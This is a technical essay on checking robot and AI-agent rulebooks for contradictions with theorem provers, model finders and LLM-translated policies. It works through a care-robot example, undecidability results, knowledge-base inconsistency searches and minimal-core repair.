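happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → holds(f, t₂)

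Here clipped(t₁, f, t₂) means that some event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f.

To find the care robot's conflict, the prover needs an axiom for states that do *not* hold. They must not begin by themselves:

¬holds(f, t₁) ∧ holds(f, t₂) ∧ t₁ < t₂ → ∃e ∃t (t₁ ≤ t < t₂ ∧ happens(e, t) ∧ initiates(e, f, t))

Suppose the robot has no money at 18:00 and must give Smith some at 22:00. Under the compliance assumption, the proof goes as follows:

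1. The robot gives Smith money at 22:00, so it has money at 22:00.
2. It had none at 18:00, so some event in between brought it money.
3. Only drug sales and legal jobs bring a robot money.
4. GEN reports that the robot has no legal job at any time that evening.
5. The robot therefore sells drugs between 18:00 and 22:00, which is illegal.

Without the second axiom, the money can simply appear at 21:00, so the pool is consistent. The conflict also disappears if GEN's report covers only 18:00, because the robot might then find a job an hour later. Even the fact that 18 comes before 22 must be in the pool unless the prover can do arithmetic.

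### Can logic describe a neural network?

Many modules in a modern robot are neural networks, which contain numbers and no sentences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that logic can represent and analyse any software module, however its makers built it. They rest this on "well-known formal results", which they mention only in a footnote. Spelled out, the main argument is:

1. A Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can do whatever a robot's software does.
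2. For any Turing machine and any input, a finite list of first-order sentences describes the machine and entails every step it takes.
3. So a first-order description of every module exists.
4. So a logical check can analyse every module.

The first three statements are right, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A description of a neural network in this style would list weights and activations. It might entail that output 17 has the value 0.83 for a certain camera image. For this to conflict with a ban on illegal acts, someone would have to write down which images show a poor patient and which motor signals amount to selling drugs. This is the problem of linking vocabularies again, but with far too many links to write by hand, and a person who could write them would have little need for the network.

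Analysing the description is also hard. For a single image, the prover would only repeat the network's arithmetic, much more slowly. A safety check has to cover every image the robot might see, and no general method can answer such questions for all programs. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever stop. Because first-order sentences can describe any of these machines, a description of the network is guaranteed to exist, but no program can decide in every case what first-order sentences entail.

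A real robot has finite memory, which removes the obstacle in theory, but 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The footnote also cites the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a program as a proof and its type as the statement proved. This doesn't help much either, because for a network that turns images into motor commands, the statement is roughly "given an image, there is a command", which doesn't establish that the command is legal.

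The method doesn't need this argument. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require only each module's declared lists, or "meta-information", which a person can write without describing the network's arithmetic. But they don't explain who should vouch for these lists.

The module's maker is the obvious candidate to write the lists. The maker knows the module best but also wants to sell it and, like COLT's start-up, may lack the expertise to judge it. Even an honest list can go out of date. COLT got its drug plan from a television drama, so a list written at the factory could not have included it. A program might construct the lists instead, but the chapter doesn't describe one.

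A hospital could at least have someone other than the maker test the module on recorded cases and compare its recommendations with its lists. If the module lists drug sales as forbidden and then recommends one, the list is inaccurate. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the lists are accurate, because the recorded cases may not include a patient like Smith.

### The cost of encoding a rulebook

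Writing eight sentences about one robot takes a few minutes. The best evidence of how long this takes for a real law comes from *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023). Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic, which lets an exception override a general rule. They worked independently for up to 7.5 hours a week. Before coding in the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the basic terms.

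| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the Act | 4 | 3 |
| Terms defined by each coder | 60, 47, 106 | 62, 26, 51 |
| Rules written by each coder | 68, 59, 70 | 43, 24, 43 |
| Average overlap in terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Average overlap in rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Overlap in terms after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Overlap in rules after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

"Cleaning" means that the researchers made the names and tenses uniform, removed filler words and corrected badly formed rules. (The article's introduction presents 4.27% and 57.64% as figures for rules, but its tables show that they refer to terms.)

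The coders disagreed less about the law than these numbers indicate, because the comparison uses the text of the rules and can count two rules with the same meaning as different. For example, one coder wrote "and not a computer program" inside a rule, while another wrote a general rule with a separate exception. The experiment was also small, and the coders encoded different sections each week, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement.

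However, a prover matches terms just as literally. One coder used a single term for "research or study" and another used eight narrower ones. If two modules of a robot used these vocabularies, the prover could not connect them without an extra rule, even if both coders understood the law the same way. The two-hour meeting was therefore probably worthwhile, and a hospital that buys modules from several suppliers should settle the shared terms before anyone writes rules.

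The hours in the experiment are a lower bound on the work required, because Witt and colleagues told the coders to leave out case law, and the research team still had to merge the files and compare the result with the courts' reading of the Act. According to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, researchers now question the value of translating law literally into code. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that every encoding is an interpretation and only the judiciary can give the authentic one. So a hospital may have no correct version of drug law to test its premises against.

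Wrong premises can do great damage even when the program applies them correctly. Witt and colleagues cite "robodebt", an automated Australian system for recovering welfare payments. Legal errors in its rules led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and the resulting settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion dollars. A consistency check might not have caught these errors, because a mistaken rule can be consistent with all the others.

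### Language models as translators

Language models can translate a rulebook in minutes, so they are an obvious way to reduce this work. But they make mistakes, and a report presented to Jersey's parliament, the States Assembly (2026), describes them as unreliable when used alone to work out how legislation applies to given facts. Two systems from 2026 are designed to catch these errors automatically.

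#### Two translations and a solver

To create test cases for AI agents that call software tools, *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.4, to translate parts of procedural manuals into two forms. The first is a list of checks for a particular scenario, such as checking that the agent does not order a new monitor if one is in stock. The second is a model of the tools, which specifies what must be true before each tool runs and what changes afterwards, much as the event calculus does for actions.

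The SMT solver Z3 then looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the translations disagree. It searches for a sequence that passes all the checks but uses a tool when the model doesn't allow it, and for one that the model allows but that fails exactly one check. A language model decides which translation to repair, and a program applies the change. The search and repair run for up to five rounds.

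The system generated 703 test cases from six manuals, and 285 survived. Only 43 of 164 cases survived for the longest manual, a guide to aircraft cabin safety with 148 tools, compared with 57 of 80 for a short airline policy with 14 tools. The cases that didn't survive didn't necessarily contain errors, because some only needed more rounds or a human reviewer. Still, with fewer than half surviving, a single unchecked translation seems a poor basis for a safety check.

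Agreement between the translations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model wrote both from the same text. If it misreads a sentence in the same way twice, Z3 cannot detect the error. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed automatically and found no such mistake, though they removed a dozen cases with other faults. Their inspection is reassuring, but they were reviewing their own system, and omissions are easy to overlook.

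The search can also miss some omissions that occur in only one of the two translations. According to the published formula, Z3 looks for misused tools only among those the checks mention. If the checks leave out a tool, the first search assumes the agent uses it correctly. The second search doesn't help, because it looks for checks that are too strict.

The paper's example shows that translating a rule into a formula can lose part of it. The rule is that an agent must check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker, but the formula requires only that *some* inventory check comes before *some* assignment. An agent could assign a picker, check the inventory and then assign another picker, and the formula would still be true even though the first assignment came too early.

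#### Rules for tool calls

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a company's policy into rules that block tool calls. Each rule connects a condition with one or more tools, for example "don't change a booking until the user has confirmed". The model must choose conditions from a fixed set that people have written and programmed beforehand. It translates the policy five times, and the system keeps only the rules that appear in at least three of the translations. Converting an airline's policy took 40 calls to the model, which cost $1.02 with a large commercial model and incurred no fees with a smaller one on the company's own machines.

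A program then tests whether each proposed rule can work. It found structural defects in 29 of the 79 rules proposed for an airline policy and 7 of the 53 proposed for a retail policy. In one case, the model turned a sentence about verifying a customer's identity at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that do the verifying, until the customer was verified. Other rules depended on information that the tool never receives.

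To measure what these tests contribute, Yu and colleagues did a separate run without any of them. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. The large commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so tests may still be necessary with a more capable translator.

A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. It passed the structural tests, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on records of past conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

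They also compared the compiled rules with a set written by hand. On the airline records, the compiled rules refused 228 calls, and the hand-written rules refused all of them too, but at least four of these refusals were wrong. Under the policy, customers cannot modify basic economy flights but can change cabin, and both sets of rules blocked the cabin change. The researchers found the mistake only by having another language model judge the refusals against the full policy and then checking its objections. Since a person and a machine can misread the same sentence in the same way, two translations by one machine surely can too.

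Both sets of retail rules failed to stop some refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. After the researchers added these cases to the hand-written set, the measured violation rate under the compiled rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The rate rose because violations that neither set had covered were now counted. All these figures come from the company that built NOMOS, which has published the rules but not the compiler, so outsiders cannot repeat the translation.

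The structural tests also examine rules mainly one at a time, which is a weakness when modules are pooled. For example, one rule might block tool A until the agent has used tool B, while another blocks B until it has used A. Each rule passes its own test, but together they make both tools unusable. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules like this, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem. A theorem prover could find the deadlock if the pool also contained the agent's duty to use one of the tools and an axiom about the order of events.

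For the care robot, both systems would start from the hospital's manual, which doesn't mention that a robot needs money before it can give any away. A language model might add this fact from general knowledge. If it doesn't, two faithful translations of the manual will match, and the prover will still miss the conflict.

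## Interpreting a proof, a model or a timeout

A prover given a set of sentences can derive a contradiction, show that the sentences are consistent, or run out of time without an answer. It answers immediately for the care robot's eight sentences but often times out on a whole hospital rulebook, and people can easily mistake a timeout for proof that the rules are consistent.

A refutation proves that the sentences, as written, cannot all be true. It doesn't show which of them is wrong, and the error may be in a factual claim rather than in the robot's duties. Adding premises cannot resolve the contradiction, so somebody has to change or remove a sentence.

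A model proves that the sentences are consistent. For the care robot without COLT, the seven truth values listed earlier form such a model, and anyone can check them against the remaining sentences by hand. Unlike a refutation, a model can be ruled out by one new sentence, such as GEN's report that the patient needs money.

A timeout proves neither a contradiction nor consistency. A fourth possible result is that the program rejects the input. *Foundational ontologies meet automatic theorem provers* (Garbacz, 2022) reports all four results from attempts to check six knowledge bases that define general notions such as object, event and time.

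### Why some checks never finish

Every contradictory set of first-order sentences has a finite refutation. A program that tries every possible inference, without postponing any forever, will eventually find the refutation and stop with the answer "contradictory".

Suppose there were also a program that stopped with the answer "consistent" on every consistent set. Then:

1. We could run the two programs in turn, one second each. Every set is either contradictory or consistent, so one of them would stop.
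2. Together they would therefore decide whether any set of first-order sentences is consistent.
3. Take any Turing machine and its input. As the previous section explained, a finite list of sentences describes the machine and entails every step it takes. Add the sentence "this machine never stops".
4. If the machine does stop, the enlarged set is contradictory. If it runs forever, the set is true of that endless run, so it is consistent.
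5. The two programs would therefore decide whether any machine stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

So the second program cannot exist. Programs can still confirm that many sets are consistent, but none of them succeeds on every consistent set.

The same argument rules out a general method for calculating from the premises how long a prover must run before an engineer can safely conclude that the pool is consistent. With such a method, the prover could decide every case by running for that long and declaring the pool consistent if it had found no contradiction. Any time limit for unrestricted first-order logic is therefore a practical compromise.

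### Rules that no finite hospital can follow

A finite model finder looks for a situation with one object in it, then two, then three, and so on. At each size it searches for a way to fill in the properties and relations that makes every sentence true. This can fail even for three short rules about robots:

- Every robot has a supervisor: ∀x ∃y Supervises(y, x)
- A supervisor's supervisor is also a supervisor: ∀x ∀y ∀z (Supervises(x, y) ∧ Supervises(y, z) → Supervises(x, z))
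- No robot supervises itself: ∀x ¬Supervises(x, x)

The rules are consistent, because an infinite group of robots numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies them if each robot supervises all those with lower numbers. But no finite group can satisfy them. If we start with any robot in a finite group and keep moving to a supervisor, we eventually meet the same robot twice. The second rule then makes that robot its own supervisor, which the rules forbid. So the model finder will try larger and larger groups forever.

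These rules are logically consistent, but a hospital with forty robots cannot follow them, probably because someone forgot to exempt the robot at the top. If the engineer adds a sentence saying that every robot is one of the forty on a list, the pool becomes contradictory and a prover can refute it.

*Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes the same difficulty in program verification, where a statement can be correct for all finite situations and still fail in an infinite one. SMT solvers then typically time out or return "unknown". The paper proposes limiting how the solver applies general rules. This produces finite models of increasing size, which can help the user find the mistake.

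Some reasonable rules have only infinite models. "Every moment is followed by a later one" is a natural premise for a robot that reasons about time, but combined with the usual properties of "before", it requires infinitely many moments. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026), in *The Triguarded Fragment*, give a geographical example. The south pole is south of the north pole, and whenever one place is south of another, a third place lies between them.

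Mistakes are easy to make in such rules. Garbacz tested TUpper, a knowledge base intended to support standards for time and measurement. One axiom puts every moment before some other moment, and another puts every other moment before a last moment called INF+. Together with a few more axioms, these two are contradictory. The prover E found the contradiction, but another prover, Darwin, timed out after an hour on the same input.

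Provers can sometimes confirm consistency without a finite model. If a complete search has drawn every useful consequence and found no contradiction, none exists. The resulting set of clauses is called *saturated*, and it implicitly describes a model that may be infinite.

Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026), in *Case Study*, used saturation on a project that classified 22,028,942 possible implications between simple algebraic equations. An implication fails if some model satisfies the first equation and violates the second. Vampire's finite model builder found such counterexamples for 13,854,015 implications, and saturation showed that another 817 fail. The model builder could not find counterexamples for 304 of these 817, even with more time. At least 196 of the 304 have no finite counterexample, and the others may have finite ones that are too large to find. Janota and colleagues say that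 finite model builders usually struggle with models of more than about 20 objects, and many wards have more patients than that.

Outside such tidy problems, infinite models are still hard to find. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023) reports that leading SMT solvers fail even on very small examples. In *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack*, Elad, Padon and Shoham (2023) built a tool to find infinite counterexamples in program verification. They report that Z3, cvc5 and Vampire either kept running without giving an answer or returned "unknown" on their problems.

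### Languages that always give an answer

An engineer can avoid undecidability by writing the pool in a more restricted language. The table gives an example of what each language allows and excludes, and its last column gives the worst case for checking consistency.

| Language | Example it can express | Example it cannot express | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | If the robot gives money, it has money | A single rule covering every patient | NP |
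| Clauses without function symbols | Every robot that sells drugs breaks the law | Every patient has a nurse | NExpTime |
| Two-variable fragment | Every patient has a nurse | A supervisor's supervisor is a supervisor | NExpTime |
| Guarded fragment | Whenever a robot gives a patient a drug, some nurse witnesses it | Every robot is either licensed or barred for every drug | 2ExpTime |
| Triguarded fragment | The nurse rule and the licence rule | A supervisor's supervisor is a supervisor | N2ExpTime |

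ExpTime means the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and 2ExpTime means the exponent itself can grow exponentially. An initial "N" means the bound applies to an idealised machine that always guesses correctly.

The two-variable fragment limits a rule to two variables, so it mainly describes pairs of things. The guarded fragment allows more variables, but a single statement, the guard, must connect all of them. "The robot gives the patient the drug" connects a robot, a patient and a drug, so it can guard a rule about all three. The licence rule has no guard because it covers every robot and every drug, including unrelated pairs. Kieroński and colleagues combine the two fragments by requiring guards only when three or more variables are involved.

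Every consistent set in each of these languages has a finite model, so none of them can express all three rules about supervisors. The first rule cannot be written in clauses without function symbols, and the second cannot be written in the last three languages. Tendera (2017), in *Finite Model Reasoning in Expressive Fragments of First-Order Logic*, notes that many extensions of the guarded and two-variable fragments allow sentences that have only infinite models.

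The triguarded fragment can express that Smith and Jones are different people, but it would become undecidable if formulas could test whether any two variables are equal.

The event calculus is a bigger problem for robots. Its rule that a state lasts until something ends it involves an event, a state and two times, and no single statement in the rule connects all four. A practical solution is to limit the check to one night, so that a hospital can list its robots, patients and half-hour periods and write out a copy of each rule for every combination. With 40 robots, 40 patients and 24 periods, a rule about all three becomes 38,400 propositional rules. A propositional solver may well handle these, but its answer will not cover the next day or a patient who arrives after the list is finished.

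Even with these languages, a solver is guaranteed to answer only eventually, so a check can still time out. A better solver or a faster computer could, in principle, settle it.

### Searching a large knowledge base in pieces

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) is a large collection of common-sense knowledge written in logic. Its developers had repeatedly found and repaired contradictions in it. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (2017), Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues searched for more contradictions in a version with 55,588 formulas.

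A prover that searches all of these formulas at once can easily miss a contradiction among ten of them. In *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, Pease and Schulz recall that some provers in competitions found contradictions in such collections only when they had a question to answer. The question directed their search to a smaller set of relevant formulas.

Schulz and colleagues had no question, so they built the smaller sets around individual symbols:

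1. Choose a symbol, such as the name of a relation.
2. Choose one or more formulas that contain it.
3. Use a filter to add related formulas, up to a limit.
4. Give the resulting set, called a probe, to the prover E for three seconds.

Combining 1,800 choices of symbol, three ways of choosing the first formulas and nine filters gave 48,600 probes. E found 653 of them contradictory and 6,566 consistent. It timed out on the other 41,381, about 85%.

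#### How relevance selection works, and what it misses

All nine filters were versions of SInE (SUMO Inference Engine). SInE relies on the assumption that people define rare terms using common ones. It collects the symbols in the starting formulas and adds any formula in which one of those symbols is the rarest. It then adds the new formulas' symbols to the collection and repeats the process.

This can separate the two sides of a conflict. Suppose the hospital's rulebook mentions illegal-act in 300 rules, one for each offence, but sell-drug in only two. SInE starts from the prohibition ¬illegal-act. It doesn't add sell-drug → illegal-act, because the rarest symbol in that rule is sell-drug. The prover therefore receives only the prohibition and correctly reports that it is consistent.

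To avoid this, the engineer can start with every formula that contains illegal-act, which includes the drug law. In the SUMO experiment, starting with all formulas that contained the chosen symbol worked for 95 symbols. Starting with only the longest formula, or the one with the most distinct symbols, worked for 81.

Other methods make different compromises. MePo, a filter developed for Isabelle's Sledgehammer, adds formulas whose symbols resemble those in the formulas already chosen. A more cautious method adds every formula that shares a symbol with the set, and repeats until there are none left to add. In a pool without equality, this keeps everything connected to the starting point, but the set is often still very large.

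The results for the nine filters show how much the size of a probe matters. Each filter produced 5,400 probes:

| Largest probe, in formulas | Contradictory | Consistent | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1,258 | 4,142 |
| 501 | 241 | 814 | 4,345 |
| 928 | 241 | 1,109 | 4,050 |
| 1,001 | 158 | 790 | 4,452 |
| 4,003 | 13 | 833 | 4,554 |
| 10,625 | 0 | 603 | 4,797 |
| 17,966 | 0 | 516 | 4,884 |
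| 20,001 | 0 | 439 | 4,961 |
| 20,001 | 0 | 204 | 5,196 |

The smallest probes probably left out formulas that the contradictions needed, and the largest ones gave E too much to search. Even with at most 101 formulas, E timed out on 77% of the probes. E could also time out on a robot's hundred rules if they are as intricate as SUMO's, although three seconds is a short limit.

If a probe is contradictory, then so is all of SUMO, because the full set contains the same formulas, but a consistent probe does not show whether the rest is consistent. *Ontohub* (2016) describes an online repository for such knowledge bases, which handles this problem by giving runs on a reduced set of axioms a separate status. A counterexample found in such a run does not settle whether the conjecture follows from the full set, because the filter may have removed an axiom that the proof needs.

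#### One mistake behind 67 alarms

The 653 contradictory probes contained 67 different inconsistent cores, all of which included the same axiom. The axiom was supposed to define the union of two sets, but it used SUMO's "instance" relation where it needed "member". When Schulz and colleagues removed the axiom, they found no more contradictions.

The axiom as printed has another fault, which goes unmentioned. It has the form "U is the union of C₁ and C₂ if and only if …", and the second half is itself a conditional that applies only if U is a set. The second half is therefore true of anything that is not a set. Smith and Jones are not sets, so the axiom makes each of them the union of C₁ and C₂, and the two patients become one person. Changing "instance" to "member" would not fix this.

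The number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistakes. The number of alarms also depends on where the search starts. Starting from the most common symbols in SUMO led to 623 of the contradictory probes, compared with 19 for random symbols and 11 for the rarest. The researchers had thought that rare symbols might lead to less thoroughly tested parts of SUMO.

Rare symbols did help in OpenCyc, another common-sense knowledge base. Starting from its 200 least frequent predicates, Schulz and colleagues found a contradiction among seven axioms, two of which confused types of temporal object with types of geographical region. A search from 400 random predicates found a second contradiction among 20 axioms, whose cause was less obvious. Relying on one way of choosing symbols would be unwise.

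### How many planted errors does a search find?

The SUMO experiment cannot show how many contradictions the search missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Schulz and colleagues addressed this by adding errors to the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of computer-checked mathematics.

The first search covered the unaltered library, which translated into 146,700 formulas. E spent up to 10 seconds on each of 286,614 probes, taking 18 hours on 50 processors, and found no contradiction. A smaller run of 3,600 probes with a 30-second limit found none either. This was unsurprising, because earlier experiments had run on the same library for weeks without finding one.

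The researchers then took more than 6,000 statements and removed the condition that certain sets are not empty. People often forget such conditions. One statement became "every natural number is a non-empty set", which is false in this library, where zero is defined as the empty set.

E searched 3,600 probes, again for up to 30 seconds each. After each round, a program corrected every altered statement that had appeared in a refutation, and E started again:

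| Round | Contradictory probes | New altered statements found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,312 | 8 |
| 2 | 853 | 18 |
| 3 | 637 | 10 |
| 4 | 238 | 8 |
| 5 | 102 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8–10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 12–15 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who stopped after round 8 would have seen no contradiction in 3,600 probes, even though 3,590 of them contained at least one altered statement. E took 29.5 seconds to find the contradiction in round 11, just within the time limit.

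The researchers then gave the remaining probes to Vampire, which found contradictions in 297 of them. After several more rounds of correction, the two provers had found 82 altered statements, and 3,188 others remained in the probes. Some of these may be harmless, because a statement can stay true after losing one of its conditions. But the experiment is strong evidence that a search that finds no contradictions in a large pool can still miss many mistakes, and that a second prover is worth running.

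### Later searches

Searches of SUMO have continued to find contradictions. In 2022 Pease and Schulz reported on a version whose translation contained 2,094,675 formulas. They generated 45,387 probes and ran Vampire on them for over a day, finding one contradiction with a 120-step proof.

The contradiction was traced to a formula about air streams, summarised as "anything located in an air stream is a gas". A bird in an air stream is not a gas, so "located in" was replaced with "part of". E and Vampire then no longer found the contradiction.

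The printed formula has a different problem. It uses the variable "?AIR" for the thing in the air stream but "?AR" for the thing that is a gas. A prover treats these as unrelated variables, so the formula means that if anything is in an air stream, *everything* is a gas. This would explain why the United Nations appears in the proof, since an organisation cannot be a gas. If the misspelling was in SUMO and not just in the article, the published correction did not fix it.

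Pease and Schulz say that they typically find a few contradictions in SUMO each year, hidden in long chains of reasoning, and that people have used it successfully in the meantime. Hidden contradictions may be acceptable for answering questions about the weather, but they are more worrying for a robot that is allowed to act only when a prover proves that the action is permissible.

When a prover finds no contradiction, that result also covers only the formulas that reached the prover. SUMO has operators for obligation and permission, but *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (Brown, Pease and Urban, 2023) describes a translation that skips formulas containing them. The paper also gives an example in which an earlier first-order translation dropped the one assumption that a proof needed. Before accepting a result of no contradiction, an engineer should compare the original rules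 with the translated ones.

Small knowledge bases can be difficult to check too. Basic Formal Ontology, a general vocabulary for scientific data, has only 369 axioms. When Garbacz tried to check it, Prover9 found nothing in about three hours and Vampire found nothing in one. Mace4 ran out of memory while looking for a model with seven objects, and any model of the axioms needs at least 35.

He then removed one axiom at a time and gave Vampire 60 seconds for each of the 369 smaller sets. It proved one set consistent in less than a second and timed out on the rest. The axiom missing from that set states that every general category, such as "role", has at least one example at some time. This result shows which axiom keeps Vampire from finishing, though it doesn't prove that the full set is consistent. A hospital could use the same method when adding a new module makes a previously quick check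 time out.

### Testing whether a pass means anything

When an engineer plants a conflict to test the prover, it should resemble a real mistake, as the altered statements in the Mizar experiment did. Adding both "the robot sells drugs" and "the robot does not sell drugs" mainly tests whether the prover is running. A better test is a set of rules from several modules that together force the robot to break a prohibition after eight or ten steps.

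Each planted conflict needs a separate run, because a prover that stops at the first contradiction may not reach the second. Each run should use the same time limit and settings as the real check. To make sure the conflict is real, the engineer can first give the prover only the sentences involved. If the prover finds the contradiction there but misses it in the full pool, the time limit is too short or the relevance filter is inadequate.

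If the prover finds 18 of 20 planted conflicts, it may still find fewer than 90% of real ones, since real conflicts may be longer or stranger than any the engineer invented. If it finds only 5, a pass on the real pool is very weak evidence that the pool has no conflicts.

A stricter version of the shared-vocabulary check tests each prohibition. A prohibition such as ¬illegal-act can take part in a refutation only if some other clause contains illegal-act without a "not". If no such clause exists, the prohibition has no effect, and the engineer has probably left out the rules that define what is illegal. The test also catches misspelled symbols, which usually appear only once. It takes a few lines of code and needs no theorem prover.

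The engineer can also ask the prover questions with known answers. *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (2017) separates statements that should follow from a knowledge base, such as "Siblings have the same mother", from statements that should not, such as "Some herbivores eat animals". For the care robot, "a robot that sells morphine does something illegal" should follow, but "every robot that gives a patient money breaks the law" should not.

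If the prover fails to derive an expected conclusion, the usual cause is a missing rule or a search that was too short. *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies* (2015) points out that the prover gives no further help in this case, so a person has to look for the cause.

After correcting a misspelled variable in a knowledge base called UFO, Garbacz found a model with a single object. This model proves consistency, but we learn little from it about a world with many different things. In such a model, the robot, Smith and the morphine could all be the same object. The engineer should therefore add the situation that matters, such as two different patients who both need money and a robot that must care for them, and look for a model again.

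In Gert-Jan Lokhorst's design for a robot that evaluates its own moral principles, a short script starts the prover Prover9 and the model generator MaGIC together, as recommended earlier, and waits until one of them finishes. In one of his cases, Prover9 needed several hours to derive the unacceptable principle that whatever is true is obligatory, so a one-minute limit would have stopped it before it found the proof.

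If both programs report success on what should be the same input, one of them has a bug or the inputs differ. If neither finishes, the pool may have only infinite models, or the problem may be too hard to solve within the time limit.

To prove a particular conclusion, the prover adds its negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If the engineer asks whether giving Smith money leads to an illegal act, the prover adds "there is no illegal act". Schulz and colleagues recommend checking that the proof uses this added sentence. If it doesn't, the premises were already contradictory, and the proof is not evidence about the gift. Even if it does, the premises could still be contradictory on their own. The engineer can check by running the prover again on only the premises used in the proof, without the added sentence. This is usually quick because there are so few premises.

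Provers are large programs and can contain bugs, so a separate program should check their results where possible. A resolution proof is easy to check because each step combines two earlier lines by a fixed rule. The program Ivy checks Prover9's proofs. A finite model is also easy to check because a program can evaluate every sentence in it.

A claim of saturation is harder to check, because the checker must confirm that the search missed nothing. Janota and colleagues verified such claims for 261 of their 304 difficult cases. They had Vampire and E print the saturated equations as rules for simplifying expressions. Other tools then certified that simplification always ends and that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. The method works for equations but not yet for general clauses, so a hospital that gets a saturation result for its own rulebook has to trust the prover.

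## Deciding what to change after a contradiction

The refutation of the care robot's pool uses all eight premises, and deleting any one of them restores consistency. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest isolating a minimal set of contradictory premises and then making the fewest changes that remove the contradiction. Here that means one deletion, which leaves eight equally good candidates:

| Deleted premise | Kind | What the robot does if it follows the other seven |
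|---|---|---|
| needs-money | Belief | Takes care of Smith, gives him no money and concludes that he needs none |
| ¬other-legal-activity | Belief | Concludes that it has legal work and plans to give Smith the wages |
| (take-care ∧ needs-money) → give-money | General rule | Takes care of Smith without giving him money |
| give-money → have-money | General rule | Plans to give Smith money that it doesn't have |
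| have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | General rule | Expects money from neither drugs nor work |
| sell-drug → illegal-act | General rule | Sells drugs and concludes that this is legal |
| take-care | Duty | Obeys the law and neglects Smith |
| ¬illegal-act | Prohibition | Sells drugs and breaks the law |

If the robot deletes "Smith needs money", the seven remaining premises entail that Smith doesn't need money, as the first row shows, because otherwise the robot would have to break the law or neglect him. The deletion should only leave the robot unsure, since avoiding that conflict is a terrible reason to believe anything about Smith's finances.

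The third row is probably the best repair, since caring for Smith needn't mean giving him money, but counting changes can't single it out.

### Shrinking a core

The premises used in a refutation form an inconsistent core, but some of them may be unnecessary for the contradiction. *ProofPulse* (2026) describes a tool that traces which parts of a program's specification a proof relies on. Unnecessary premises in the cores from the SMT solver Z3 distorted the tool's results, and removing them cut one group of false positives from 24 to 21.

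A cheap first step, described in *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2014), is to run the solver again on the core alone, take the premises of the new refutation, and repeat until the set stops shrinking. This doesn't guarantee a minimal core. Deletion-based extraction, which *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) summarises, does:

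1. Remove one premise and test the rest.
2. If the rest is still contradictory, leave the premise out for good.
3. If the rest is consistent, put the premise back.
4. Do the same for every other premise.

Each premise needs only one test. If removing a premise makes the set consistent, every smaller set without that premise is also consistent, so the premise stays necessary as the core shrinks.

The order in which the engineer tests the premises can change the result. Suppose the refutation used the care robot's eight premises plus "Smith is a poor patient" and "poor patients need money". If the engineer first removes GEN's report that Smith needs money, the two extra premises still imply it, so the report stays out and the final core has nine premises. If the engineer starts with the extra premises, both stay out and the core has eight. Both cores are minimal, but only the second is as small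 as possible.

Minimal cores are hard to find even in propositional logic. *A Scalable Algorithm for Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* classifies the problem as D<sup>P</sup>-complete, which reflects its two requirements that the core must be contradictory and that removing any one premise must make it consistent.

In first-order logic, any of these tests may time out. If one does, the engineer should keep the premise and record that nobody has proved the core minimal. The contradiction is still real, but deleting that premise might not remove it. Running a model finder alongside the prover helps, because step 3 needs a proof of consistency. *Anytime answer set optimization via unsatisfiable core shrinking* (2016) limits the time for each test, starting with a small part of the core and doubling the size of that part.

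The engineer should also shrink the original sentences, not just their translation. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* gives an example where the translated core is minimal but the original core is not.

### Overlapping cores

A pool can contain several contradictions, and a repair must remove at least one premise from each. Suppose the robot has three duties tonight:

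1. Stay with Smith from midnight until six.
2. Tidy the storeroom at two.
3. Count the bed linen in the laundry at three.

The robot can't be in two rooms at once. If we treat that fact as fixed, the minimal cores are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of each core, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets here are {1} and {2, 3}, so the robot can either leave Smith alone or skip both chores.

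The "fewest changes" rule picks {1}, so the robot leaves Smith alone and does the chores. If the hospital instead gives the duties weights of 10, 1 and 1, repair {1} has a total weight of 10 and the other repair has a total of 2. The robot then picks the repair with the lower total and skips the chores.

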